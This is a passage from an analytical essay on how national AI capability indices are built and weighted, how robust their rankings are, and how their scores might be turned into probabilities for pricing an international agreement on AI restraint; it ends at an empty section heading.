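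The statisticians Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli described the general problem in 2013. They proposed measuring an indicator's importance by how much less the total scores would vary, on average, among countries with the same value on that indicator. By this measure, an indicator's importance often differed greatly from what the index-makers had declared. This is partly because indicators are correlated, and the correlations can prevent index-makers from achieving the balance they intended by adjusting the weights.

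### Counting the same strength more than once

Campello and colleagues measured how closely scores in Tortoise's seven groups correlate across the 62 countries. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores lie on a straight upward line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Research and commercial ventures correlate at 0.86, research and development at 0.85, and development and commercial ventures at 0.83. These three groups carry 64% of the total weight. A country with a large technology sector is likely to score well on all three, so the index may count the same strength three times.

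The published correlations also allow a rough estimate of effective importance. Suppose that scores in all seven groups are equally spread out, so that only the weights and the overlaps matter. Each group would then correlate with the total score as follows:

| Group | Weight | Implied correlation with total score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| Commercial ventures | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Talent | 0.15 | 0.80 |
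| Development | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Infrastructure | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Operating environment | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Government strategy | 0.04 | 0.47 |

Development correlates with the total almost as strongly as commercial ventures do, although it has little more than half their weight. It correlates with the total more strongly than talent does, despite having a slightly lower weight, because it correlates more strongly with the two most heavily weighted groups. The groups' real spreads are not equal, so the exact figures would differ.

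A pillar's close correlation with the overall score does not show that the pillar makes countries succeed. In a separate ranking also called the Global AI Index, the technology industry federation WITSA (2026) reports that the entrepreneurship and investment pillars correlate most closely with the overall score, and that entrepreneurship has the lowest average. It concludes that "the scarcest capability is the decisive one". But the pillars are part of the score, so some correlation is inevitable, and the rest could come from a wide spread of scores on a pillar or its overlap with other pillars.

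Campello and colleagues reduce double counting by replacing the weighted sum with a formula called the Choquet integral. When two groups overlap, the formula takes some of their weight and applies it only to the higher of the two scores, so a country that does well on both gains less from the second. They also vary the weights in simulations to see how much the ranking depends on them.

This correction is right if two indicators measure the same thing, as a country's AI papers and the citations to them may. It is less clearly right for frontier development. Chips and money probably go together across countries, but a developer needs both, so it would be a mistake to discount one because it usually accompanies the other. A correlation coefficient cannot show whether two indicators duplicate each other or measure separate requirements. Deciding that requires a view of how developers build frontier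 models.

### Letting a strength make up for a shortage

All three of Stanford's formulas, like Tortoise's weighted sum, allow high scores in some areas to offset low scores in others. A country with zero for infrastructure and 100 for everything else would score 89 under Tortoise's 2023 weights and about 83 under Stanford's 2024 weights. A reader could not tell from either total that the country had no computers on which to train a model.

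A frontier training run needs all of its main inputs at the same time, and an ordinary average hides a severe shortage of any one of them. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, does so much less. For a country that scores 90 for researchers and 5 for chips, the arithmetic mean is (90 + 5) ÷ 2 = 47.5, while the geometric mean is √(90 × 5) = 21.2. The choice can reverse a ranking:

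| Country | Researchers | Chips | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The choice of method also affects how much each improvement would raise country A's score. Five more points for either chips or researchers would raise its arithmetic mean by 2.5. But the extra chips would raise its geometric mean from 21.2 to 30, while the extra researchers would raise it only to 21.8. If chips are the bottleneck, the geometric mean gives the more sensible result.

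The UN's Human Development Index has used a geometric mean since 2010. Geometric means work poorly with min-max scores because the weakest country on each indicator receives a zero, and a single zero makes its overall score zero. An index-maker would have to set a minimum above zero, and choosing 1 rather than 10 would greatly change the scores of countries near the bottom. A geometric mean also doesn't show how much of each input is enough, so a country could score 45 for chips and still have too few to train a frontier model.

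Allowing some offsetting is arguably reasonable. A rich government can make up for a lack of chips or researchers by buying and hiring from abroad, as long as other countries will sell and people will move. Skill can also reduce the need for computing power. Iida and colleagues point out that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba performed about as well as Western ones at a fraction of the development cost. 刘 reports an ISTIC estimate that leading Chinese models use computing power 30.4% more efficiently than leading American ones.

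ISTIC's measure divides a model's score on an intelligence index by the scale of its training computation. This may favor developers with smaller training runs, because performance usually rises more slowly than computation. Even if the measure is accurate, a 30% advantage would make up for a modest shortage of chips but not for a near-total lack of them, and ISTIC still lists high-performance computing among China's weaknesses. An index that estimates a state's chance of reaching the frontier would therefore need to let strength in one input make up for weakness in another, but only up to a limit. That limit would need to be different for an open chip market and for one under export controls.

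### How a country can improve and lose points

A min-max score measures a country's position between the lowest and highest values, so it can fall even when the country's own value rises. Between 2023 and 2025, private AI investment in China rose by 60% to $12.41 billion, while American investment more than quadrupled to $285.88 billion. If the lowest country had no private AI investment in either year, China's score on this indicator would fall from 11.5 to 4.3 out of 100.

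Such a fall may reflect a real drop in a country's chance of reaching the frontier. That chance depends on matching the best models at a future date, so a country that grows more slowly than the leader may be losing ground. But the score would fall even if the extra American money went into applications and had no effect on the cost of a frontier model. In a bargain led by the United States, the payer's own investment boom could also reduce what it owed. Parties could avoid this by using fixed reference points instead of each year's highest and lowest values, but they would need to update those points as the frontier moved.

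The trend in the gap between two countries can also depend on the index. On Stanford's scores, the American lead over China grew from 29.89 points for 2023 to 41.65 for 2024, while the ISTIC figures that 刘 reports show it shrinking by about two points over the same period. The two indices use different indicators and weights, and Stanford also changed its indicators between editions. Neither trend can replace a comparison of the two countries' best models.

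### How the index-makers defend their weights

Fattorini and colleagues write that Stanford's rankings "heavily rely" on the weights and that other people may reasonably prefer different ones. They publish each weight, explain many of the reductions and let users change the weights with sliders. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the page hosting the ranking, presents the default weights as the team's own assessment of relative importance. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, research director Vanessa Parli describes the adjustable weights as unique among national AI indices.

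The alternatives also have problems. Fattorini and colleagues argue that equal weights may oversimplify and introduce bias, because a minor indicator counts as much as a major one. They also consider principal component analysis, a statistical method that combines correlated indicators into a smaller number of uncorrelated measures and sets the weights by how much of the variation each captures. Its results are harder to interpret. It also has a drawback for a negotiator, because it can give a large weight to something that differs greatly between countries but has no effect on their ability to train a frontier model.

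A third option is to use regression to find the weights that best predict an outcome, with a theoretical model to guide the choice of variables. This comes closest to what a negotiator needs, because the outcome could be whether a state reached the frontier. But only two countries clearly have, which is too few to estimate reliable weights for dozens of indicators.

The defence is persuasive for a public tool. A ministry that cares mainly about education can move the sliders and see how its country compares. A negotiator could set most of the weights to zero and keep only investment, computing power and models. But an agreement needs one set of weights that both sides accept, and the sliders let each side produce the score it prefers.

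Suppose an index contained only AI patents and notable models, and the lowest country had none of either. On 2023 figures, China would score 100 for patents and about 25 for models, while the United States would score roughly 35 for patents and 100 for models. With equal weights, the United States would lead by about 67 to 62. If patents counted for 60%, China would lead by about 70 to 61. Campello and colleagues note that the European Commission advises officials to justify weights with sound ethical, scientific or legal arguments. Here that would mean explaining why a patent is better or worse evidence of frontier capability than a model. Neither Stanford's four experts nor Tortoise set out to do this.

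## How much the rankings change when the method changes

The choice of weights would matter little to a negotiator if every defensible set of weights produced much the same ranking. A ranking is called robust if it changes little when other reasonable methods are used to build it. Besides choosing weights, index-makers decide which indicators to keep from one edition to the next and what to do when a country has no figure for an indicator.

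### Redrawing Tortoise's weights

Campello and colleagues tested how robust Tortoise's 2023 index is to changes in its weights. They kept the scores of all 62 countries in its seven groups of indicators but replaced the official weights with random ones, drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each group. They ranked the countries with these weights and repeated this many times. They then combined the results into one ranking that doesn't depend on any particular set of weights by comparing countries two at a time. Germany would go above Canada, for example, if it ranked higher in more than half of the draws.

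They compared it with Tortoise's ranking using the Kendall tau distance, the share of country pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The distance is 0 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. Here it was about 0.30, so about 570 of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 countries changed order.

This is a harsh test, because in some draws a government's AI strategy counts for more than all of the country's research, which few people would defend. In a second test, Campello and colleagues therefore kept Tortoise's order of importance, from research at the top to government strategy at the bottom, and varied only the sizes of the weights. The rankings from individual draws differed less from one another, but the merged ranking still had a distance of 0.26 from Tortoise's.

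| Country | Tortoise 2023 | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

The United States and China hold the first two places in both tests. The United Kingdom stays fourth only under Tortoise's order of importance. Its rank seems to depend on the view that research and commercial ventures matter most, so a negotiator who thought computing infrastructure mattered more would have no reason to accept it.

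The top ten is more stable than the rest of the list. Eight or nine of its 45 pairs change order in the first test, and six in the second. For the overall figure to reach 30% in the first test, about a third or more of the pairs among the other 52 countries must have changed order. Most of the states that a coalition might pay for restraint are among those 52.

The 26% in the second test is surprisingly high. If the team sorted the same kind of random numbers as before, the weights would have averaged about 0.25 for research, 0.21 for commercial ventures and 0.18 for talent, close to Tortoise's own 0.26, 0.24 and 0.15. The figure may be high because countries in the lower part of the list have such similar scores that small changes in the weights reorder many of them, or because of an error in the calculation. A government that wanted to rely on the figure could check it using the team's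 published code.

In one example, Canada and South Korea swap places when the weight of infrastructure rises from 0.11 to 0.12 and that of the operating environment falls from 0.06 to 0.05. If both groups of indicators are scored from 0 to 100, this change can alter the gap between two countries by at most two points, so Canada and South Korea were no more than two points apart. A payment formula should use scores rather than ranks, because a payment based on rank would jump when the two countries swapped, while one based on the score would barely move.

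Campello and colleagues also kept Tortoise's weights and changed only the formula, using the Choquet integral to correct for double counting. This changed the order of 21% or 29% of country pairs, depending on how they estimated the overlap between groups. The United Kingdom stayed fourth in one version, but South Korea overtook it in the other.

The team recommends its merged rankings as more robust than Tortoise's. With fully random weights, the ranking from a single draw was typically at a distance of about 0.25 from Tortoise's ranking, compared with about 0.1 from the merged rankings. This is an advantage for a government that wants to avoid arguing about weights. But a compromise between many rankings will be close to those rankings, so the result is not evidence that the merged list measures AI capacity better. The team also reports how often each country takes each place and calls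 these shares probabilities, but the shares describe the choice of weights, not the chance of any event in the world.

### Two Stanford rankings for the same year

Random weights are hypothetical, but Stanford has changed a published ranking by revising its method. The 2025 edition recalculates the 2023 ranking, and Outlook Business gives the revised ranks.

| Country | Rank for 2023, 2024 edition | Rank for 2023, 2025 edition | Rank for 2024, 2025 edition |
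|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| India | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Within the 2025 edition, the United Kingdom rose by one place between 2023 and 2024, but its new rank is two places lower than the one published a year earlier. India rose by either four places or one, depending on which comparison is used. If an agreement adjusted payments each year according to a state's progress, the choice of baseline could decide whether the United Kingdom's payment went up or down.

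AI Spectrum India gives different dates for India's rise, from seventh in 2024 to third in 2025. It probably confuses the year of publication with the year of the data, since Fattorini and colleagues say the new data run through 2024.

The summary of the release mentions "refined indicator coverage" and a "streamlined indicator set", but doesn't break down how much of a country's movement comes from dropped indicators, new weights or corrections to old data. Neither AI Spectrum India nor Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up* lists a separate pillar for education.

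The loss of that pillar may have hurt the United Kingdom. In the 2024 edition, the UK had the most AI degree programmes in English, so it scored the full 100 points on that indicator. The indicator made up 2.6% of the total score and therefore contributed 2.6 of the UK's 27.21 points. France, in sixth place, was 4.7 points behind. If Stanford dropped the indicator or gave it much less weight, that change alone could have removed much of the UK's lead over the countries below it.

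France's change in rank is harder to trace. The 2024 edition ranked it sixth for 2023, with 22.54 points. The Hitavada's *India* (2025), a newspaper report on the next edition, lists seven advanced economies that India overtook or stayed ahead of: South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Germany and France. South Korea was fourth and the United Kingdom fifth. If the rest of the list is also in rank order, France was tenth at best for 2024, and lower if the newspaper left out any countries in between. Unlike the British and Indian revisions, this comparison uses data from two different years, so part of the fall could be real.

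Fattorini and colleagues warned about such movements in the 2024 edition. Only about nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth, and they advised readers to treat ranks outside the top few flexibly because slight changes in weights could alter them significantly. They also noted that one unusual value can shift a country away from its past ranks, and planned to add three- or five-year averages. These would smooth out an unusual year, such as one with a large takeover of an AI company, but would not remove a jump caused by a new method.

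The original description of the 2017–2023 rankings divides countries into three tiers. The United States and China are at the top, a more stable middle tier includes the United Kingdom and India, and a volatile lower tier includes France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The 2025 revision puts both the United Kingdom and India below fifth place for 2023. Their ranks had been stable partly because the same method was used for every year.

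If an agreement named one edition, the parties would be protected from later revisions. But they would have to choose between two Stanford rankings for 2023 that differ by three places for both Britain and India, and each government would know which ranking suited it.

### Is China catching up?

The United States is ahead of China in all the rankings, but the gap in their published scores seems to be widening in some and narrowing in others.

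| Index and edition | Year of data | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTIC, 2024 release | 2023 | 74.7 | 52.7 | 22.0 |
| ISTIC, 2025 release | 2024 | 77.97 | 58.01 | 19.96 |
| ISTIC, 2026 release | 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 |
| Stanford, 2024 edition | 2023 | 70.06 | 40.17 | 29.89 |
| Stanford, 2025 edition | 2024 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 41.65 |

The two Stanford rows come from different methods, so subtracting one gap from the other doesn't show that the American lead grew by 12 points. Measuring the change would require 2023 scores calculated with the 2025 method. Outlook Business gives revised 2023 ranks for India and the United Kingdom but no revised scores for the two leaders, so it is unknown whether Stanford's gap grew or shrank between 2023 and 2024.

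Stanford's 2024 edition applied one method to 2017–2023, so its rankings for those years can be compared. The United States overtook China in 2018 and had nearly twice its score by 2023. When Stanford published these results, Ray Perrault, who directs the steering committee of its AI Index, said that the gap "is actually widening" and pointed to the creation and funding of companies, according to ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China in Stanford's new ranking*. Even this series needs some caution, because several indicators have no data for the early years. For example, figures for internet speed and social media begin in 2020.

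ISTIC's series may have a similar problem. Its latest report puts the gap for 2023 at 22.02 points, as 刘 writes. That matches the scores ISTIC first published for that year, reported in *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year* (Liu, 2024). The 19.96 points for 2024 also match the original scores, reported in The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows*. These matches are consistent with two explanations. ISTIC may have kept its method unchanged, in which case the three gaps are comparable. Or it may have changed its indicators or weights without recalculating earlier years, in which case part of the narrowing could come from those changes.

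The choice of indicators explains much of the difference between the indices, even without national bias. 刘 reports that China gained more than ten points on the United States in each of four indicators, including patents per person and open-source activity, but fell further behind in venture capital. An index that gives more weight to private investment will therefore tend to show a wider gap than one that gives more weight to patents and open-source projects. ISTIC is part of the Chinese government, and ABC News mentions that Stanford's institute has ties to Silicon Valley. These ties could bias the indices, but ISTIC has put the United States first in all seven of its annual rankings, so its order at least does not favor China.

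Arena's user ratings compare the best models directly, and in 2026 Stanford HAI put the top American model 39 points ahead of the top Chinese one. Under the usual rating formula, users would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons, ignoring ties. That is a much smaller lead than Stanford's country scores suggest. But Arena measures the preferences of ordinary users, who may not notice differences on very hard tasks. According to 刘, ISTIC finds the United States ahead in coding, AI agents and mathematical reasoning, and China strong in video generation.

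A negotiator might care more about the inputs for future models than about the quality of current ones. The United States has a large lead in those inputs. 刘 reports that it received over 80% of the world's venture investment in computing infrastructure in 2025. China's best models could be close to America's while its capacity to build the next generation falls further behind, and a single score for each country would hide this.

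### Missing data

Fattorini and colleagues argue that filling gaps in the data with the median, as Stanford does, limits the loss of information and avoids biases that more complex methods might introduce. They acknowledge that other ways of filling gaps could change the ranking, and suggest that a future version might let users test this.

Stanford normally required a country to have figures for at least 70% of the indicators, averaged over three years. Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey fell short, but it included them because of their strategic importance and told users to interpret their results with caution. In 2023 Russia had figures for only 55% of the indicators and Saudi Arabia for 57%, compared with 83% for China and 98% for France and the United States. Saudi Arabia still ranked in the top ten of Stanford's narrower index of policy and public engagement.

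Some of the missing values are for the indicators closest to frontier development. In 2023, only 75% of countries had a figure for supercomputers, and 42% for foundation models. The Top500 list leaves out countries with no qualifying machine, so a missing supercomputer figure probably means zero in most cases. Stanford's rule replaces it with the median of the countries that have listed machines, so a country with none would score higher than a country with a small one. The benefit is only a fraction of a point, since the median is far below the American total, but the rule erases the difference between having no supercomputer and having a few.

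Gaps in the LinkedIn data could matter much more. Five indicators use LinkedIn profiles, and between 67% and 69% of countries had figures for them in 2023. Together they account for about 10.5 of the 100 available points, which is more than the gap between third and tenth place. A country with none of these figures is assumed to resemble the median country on all five. Real values would rarely be at the extremes, so the likely error is well below 10 points, but it could easily move a country several places.

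When an indicator is missing for every country, Stanford instead drops it for that year and shares its weight among the others, as happened with semiconductor exports in 2023. If the weight stayed within the infrastructure pillar, as the formula for pillar scores implies, internet speed rose from 3.7% of the total score to 5.1%, which moved it above having a national AI strategy. The published weights remained the same, so a government would have to check each year's data coverage to learn an indicator's actual weight.

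Missing figures can also make a country look weaker than it is. According to Outlook Business, Stanford cautioned in its 2025 release that its data may not capture the full scale of China's AI sector. Filling gaps with the median is especially unsuitable for a country that is far above the median on most measures. It would understate the capacity of a secretive state with a large programme, and a coalition might value that kind of state's restraint most.

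### Who comes third

The United States and China hold the top two places under every change of weights that Campello and colleagues tried, in both Stanford editions, and in six consecutive ISTIC rankings. In each of the last three years, China's score in ISTIC's index was at least 14 points above the third-placed country's, a lead too large for a minor adjustment to overturn.

The rankings depend on whether an index measures national totals of AI activity. China is eighth in the Oxford Insights readiness index, and Luxembourg leads Stanford's ranking when the scores are adjusted for population. On Stanford's index of policy and public engagement, the United Kingdom was second for 2023 and Belgium third. No set of weights could make these rankings agree with rankings of national totals, because they measure different things.

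The top ten is fairly stable when the weights change but the data don't. Eight of Tortoise's top ten countries remain there with random weights, and nine remain when the weights are ranked in the same order as Tortoise's. Changing the publisher has a larger effect. Only six countries are in the top ten of both Tortoise's 2023 index and Stanford's original ranking for that year. Canada, Israel, Switzerland and Finland are only in Tortoise's top ten, while India, the United Arab Emirates, France and Japan are only in Stanford's.

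A negotiator would most want a reliable answer about third place, since a state just behind the two leaders could be the first to catch up if they stopped. Tortoise ranked Singapore third in 2023, while Stanford's 2024 edition ranked it tenth. ISTIC and Stanford's 2024 edition both ranked the United Kingdom third for 2023, but Stanford's revision moved it down to sixth. For 2024, Stanford ranked India third and ISTIC ranked the United Kingdom third. An agreement that offered the largest payment to the third-ranked state would therefore pay a different government depending on the index and edition it specified.

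## Turning an index score into a probability

If the parties named one index and one edition, they would know which state ranks third. To work out what to pay that state, they would still have to convert its score into the probability used in the pricing rule.

### What the conversion requires

An analyst must first define an outcome with a deadline and a clear test, such as having a model within three months of the world's best by the end of 2031. The history of nuclear weapons shows how much the deadline matters. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans counts 17 states that launched a dedicated project to build the bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, as did three of the ten that began later. Only South Africa, among those three, needed less than ten years, so a ten-year deadline would lower the later group's success rate from three in ten to one in ten.

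The analyst then needs past cases of both success and failure, each with a score that predates the outcome. Researchers who study war have many such cases. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, 1,042 of them at war. Only two states have reached the AI frontier, or one if the test is strict enough to exclude China.

Finally, the analyst needs a curve that links scores to outcomes and a way to check its calibration, meaning whether events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in five days given a 20% chance of rain. Checking this for states would take many attempts. If 100 states like India tried to reach the frontier, an estimate of 1.5% would imply one or two successes, and an estimate of 16% would imply about 16. India's result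 alone would do little to show which estimate is better, because failure is the likelier outcome under both.

A country's rank contains too little information to estimate its chance of reaching the frontier. India is third in the 2025 edition of Stanford's index, and would still be third with any score between South Korea's 17.24 and China's 36.95. Its rank could be the same whether its chance of success were 40% or 0.4%. Some country would rank third even in a year when no country outside the top two had any prospect of catching up.

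Scores record the distances between countries, but a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of reaching the frontier. If it did, the American score of 78.60 would imply a 21% chance that the United States fails to reach the frontier, even though it is already there. If success were worth $100 billion, reading scores as percentages would also have cut the value of Britain's chance by more than $10 billion between the last two editions of Stanford's index, which used different methods.

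### Three prices for India

The usual tool for relating a measurement to a yes-or-no outcome is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from near 0 to near 1. For Stanford's scores it could take this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((30 − score) ÷ s))

Here exp is the exponential function. A state with a score of 30 has a 50% chance, and s sets how gradually the chance changes on either side of that score. King and Zeng explain such curves by imagining a hidden quantity, such as a country's propensity to go to war, that produces the event when it passes a threshold. For AI, s would reflect how much success depends on things the score leaves out, such as good management or access to foreign chips. If the score captured everything that matters, s would be close to zero and every state above 30 would succeed.

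The table applies two such curves to the 2025-edition scores that Outlook Business reports. The values 30, 2 and 5 are illustrative, not estimated from data.

| Country | Score | Chance with s = 2 | Chance with s = 5 | Score read as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78.60 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 79% |
| China | 36.95 | 97% | 80% | 37% |
| India | 21.59 | 1.5% | 16% | 22% |
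| South Korea | 17.24 | 0.2% | 7% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 16.64 | 0.1% | 6% | 17% |

If success is worth $100 billion, India would receive about $1.5 billion with the steeper curve, $16 billion with the gentler one and $22 billion if the negotiator treats the score as a percentage. The relative gap between the two curves is even larger for weaker candidates such as Britain, which would receive about $125 million with the steeper curve and $6.5 billion with the gentler one.

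The curve's position matters as much as its steepness. With s = 2, moving the midpoint from 30 to 25 raises India's price to about $15 billion, and moving it to 35 lowers the price to about $120 million. All of these curves put the United States and China above 50% and the other three countries below 50%.

### Why the steepest curve always fits best

Normally an analyst would choose the curve that makes the known outcomes most probable, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Suppose that the United States and China count as successes and the other three countries as failures. With the midpoint at 30, the results are:

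| s | Probability of all five known outcomes | India's chance | India's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 16% | $16 billion |
| 2 | 95% | 1.5% | $1.5 billion |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.02% | $22 million |
| 0.5 | over 99.99% | 0.000005% | $5,000 |

The fit keeps improving as s shrinks. Any cut-off between India's score and China's separates the successes from the failures perfectly, so a steeper curve brings every predicted probability closer to the known result. The best fit is a vertical step, which gives India no chance. India's price falls from $16 billion to $5,000 with no new information about India.

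This problem is called complete separation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) credits Albert and Anderson with proving in 1984 that separation always makes at least one maximum likelihood estimate infinite. In the India example, the infinite estimate is the steepness of the curve, 1 ÷ s. The paper's example is the Philadelphia 76ers, a basketball team that lost its first 17 games of the 2014–15 season. The maximum likelihood estimate of the team's strength was minus infinity, which implies that it could never win, but the software printed a large negative number and gave no warning.

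Separation can affect even a large sample if one group in it has no successes. *Regression and other stories* (2026) discusses a 1964 US election poll in which no Black respondent supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. The fitted model therefore implied that essentially no Black voter in the country did. A political scientist would recognise this as an accident of the sample. The same accident is harder to recognise in a model of AI prospects, because nobody has a larger sample of states to compare it with.

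Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) warn in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* that near-certain predictions from separated data may be misplaced unless the process that produced the data also has a perfect split. For AI, that would mean a real threshold in Stanford's score below which no state could succeed. The five scores are compatible with either such a threshold or a chance of success that rises gradually with the score.

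Adding the rest of Stanford's ranking would not help, because every other country scores below the United Kingdom and would count as another failure on the same side of the gap. The analyst needs overlapping cases, such as a low-scoring state that reached the frontier or a high-scoring one that tried and failed.

Perfect splits, known as separation, are common in small samples even when the predictor has no effect. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on methods for dose-finding trials, reports 10,000 simulations in which the treatment made no difference. Separation appeared in 18% of them with 49 observations, in 3% with 98 and in none with 490. But chance is a poor explanation for the Stanford split. If two of 36 countries had reached the frontier at random, the probability that they would hold the top two places is 1 in 630. The score is clearly related to success,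 partly because it counts each country's notable models. The split doesn't show how fast the chance of success falls as scores drop below China's, and India's estimated probability depends on that rate.

Even if the negotiators knew the right steepness, they would face a smaller error. King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. When the steepness is known, their rough formula for the error in the curve's position is

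(m − 0.5) ÷ (n × m × (1 − m))

where n is the number of cases and m is the average probability of success. With two successes among 36 countries, the result is about −0.24, which means that the estimated odds are about a fifth too low. India's 1.5% would become 1.9%, and its price would rise by about $400 million. That is a large sum, but it is small beside the differences between the curves.

### What prior assumptions would add

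An analyst can stop the curve from turning into a vertical step by adding a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. The best-known automatic prior comes from a method the statistician David Firth published in 1993. Kosmidis and Firth prove that for logistic regression this method always gives finite estimates and pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half. King and Zeng also mention that it can produce an answer when one measurement separates the outcomes perfectly.

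Beiser-McGrath (2020) explains in *Separation and Rare Events* that, for a single yes-or-no predictor, Firth's method amounts to adding half an observation to each combination of predictor and outcome. Suppose the analyst records only whether a state scores above or below 30. In the five-country example, none of the three states below 30 has succeeded. Adding half a success and half a failure gives each of them a chance of 0.5 ÷ (3 + 1) = 12.5%, so India's price is $12.5 billion. If the analyst includes all 36 countries in the 2024 edition's comparison, 34 are below 30, and the chance is 0.5 ÷ (34 + 1) = 1.4%. India's price falls by about $11 billion because the analyst has added countries that may never have considered building a frontier model.

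Under the Cauchy prior, another common default, very steep curves are unlikely but not impossible. According to Beiser-McGrath, the prior assumes that moving the predictor from one standard deviation below its average to one above plausibly changes a probability by no more than the step from 50% to 99%. For the five Stanford scores, a curve at that limit with its midpoint at 30 gives India a chance of about 30%, far higher than either curve in the worked example gives.

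These defaults can also mislead. Beiser-McGrath looks at wars between nuclear powers. The data contain no such wars in 805 observations, and 62 wars in about 455,000 observations of other pairs of countries. Yet Firth's method estimates a higher rate of war between nuclear powers than between other pairs. Beiser-McGrath concludes that any default remedy for separation builds in assumptions that may not suit the case.

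Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, finds that Firth's prior often adds too much information, producing narrower ranges than even a highly sceptical researcher would choose. In the article's *Technical Appendix* (2016), Rainey proves that for extreme values of the separated estimate, the analyst's conclusions follow the prior. The India table shows why the prior matters so much. Curves with s = 1 and s = 0.5 fit the five outcomes almost equally well, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either, yet one gives a probability more than 4,000 times the other's.

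With a prior, the analyst can average over the curves instead of choosing one, as King and Zeng recommend. If s = 1, s = 2 and s = 5 are equally plausible, India's average chance is (0.02% + 1.5% + 15.7%) ÷ 3, or about 5.7%, nearly four times the chance under the middle curve. The average is a coherent basis for a price, but almost all of it comes from the gentlest curve, and the equal weights are an assumption.

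Rainey advises researchers to choose a prior for substantive reasons and objects to judging it by whether the result looks reasonable. Negotiators would find this advice hard to follow because each side can work out the price any prior implies before agreeing to it. India would therefore have a reason to argue for gentle curves, and the coalition for steep ones.

### Whether a state tries and whether it succeeds

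The worked example has another flaw, which better statistics would not fix. Frontier odds are the chance that a state succeeds if it tries, but the example counts India, South Korea and the United Kingdom as failures without establishing that any of them made a national attempt to reach the frontier.

Ten of the 17 nuclear weapons projects that Hymans studied succeeded, or 59%, but only about 5% of the world's roughly 190 states have ever built a bomb. An analyst who counted every state without a bomb as a failed attempt would badly underestimate a determined government's chance of success.

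A promise of restraint also denies later governments the option of trying to reach the frontier, which they may want. A forecast of whether a state will reach the frontier does not show what that option is worth. The steep curve gives India a 1.5% chance of getting there. If India is certain to try, its chance of success is 1.5% and the price of its promise is $1.5 billion. But if it has only a 10% chance of trying, its chance of success when it tries is 15%, and the price is $15 billion.

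A coalition could object that a state with the means to try has probably decided that success isn't worth the cost, so the full $15 billion overstates what it gives up. This is a fair reason to subtract the cost of an attempt from the payment, but a weaker reason to lower the probability, because lower training costs or a new security threat could change the government's decision.

Indices of current activity mix a state's ability with its decision to try, since much of the activity that Fattorini and colleagues measure results from spending decisions. If two states have equally good engineers, equal wealth and the same access to chips, but only one has begun to fund large models, that state will have more notable models and probably more investment. Its score will be higher, although both states might do equally well if they tried. Basing a payment on the score would mean treating the other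 state's existing restraint as weakness.

Limiting the data to states that tried would create a different bias. Governments are more likely to start a project when they expect it to work, so the 59% success rate is probably too high for a typical state that never sought the bomb.

Hymans doubts that technical capacity explains which states succeed in building nuclear weapons. Most of the states that began after 1970 had already run a research reactor, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain started with almost no nuclear experience and finished quickly. Hymans attributes many of the later failures to leaders who interfered with their scientists' work. An index of nuclear activity would have counted the later states' reactors but not their poor management. AI indices could have the same problem, since counts of papers, patents and supercomputers do not show whether a government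 could run a large training project well.

### Using a score to adjust an estimate

A defender of the indices could accept all of this and still use a score as one piece of evidence among several, because scores can help to rank states. If the parties had already agreed on other grounds to pay South Korea $5 billion, India's higher score would be a reason to offer India at least as much, provided other defensible methods also ranked India higher.

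A score can also update an estimate from another source. Suppose that a panel of experts puts a state's chance of success at 4% before looking at the index. That is the same as odds of 1 to 24. Suppose also that 60% of the states that succeed had scores above 20 before they tried, compared with 15% of those that fail. A score above 20 is then four times as common among the successes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

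(1 ÷ 24) × 4 = 1 ÷ 6

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of 1 in 7, or about 14%. With success worth $100 billion, the score raises the price from $4 billion to about $14 billion.

This is better than reading the score as a percentage, because it starts from an explicit estimate and shows the parties how far the score moved it. But the 60% and the 15% are invented, and the same shortage of past cases makes them hard to estimate. If 30% of the failures had scores above 20, the ratio would be two and the final probability under 8%. The panel would also have to avoid counting evidence twice. Experts who already know about a country's investment, researchers and supercomputers know much of what goes into its score, so learning the score should raise their odds by much less than a factor of four.

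## Whether past rankings identified the states that reached the frontier

The 60% and 15% in that example were invented, but old rankings allow a rough check on such figures. Oxford Insights and Tortoise both ranked countries in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, and we can now see which of those countries went on to build leading models. This kind of check, called a backtest, applies a forecasting rule to old data and compares the predictions with what happened. The rule here is that the countries at the top of a 2019 ranking would reach the frontier.

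### The rankings of 2019

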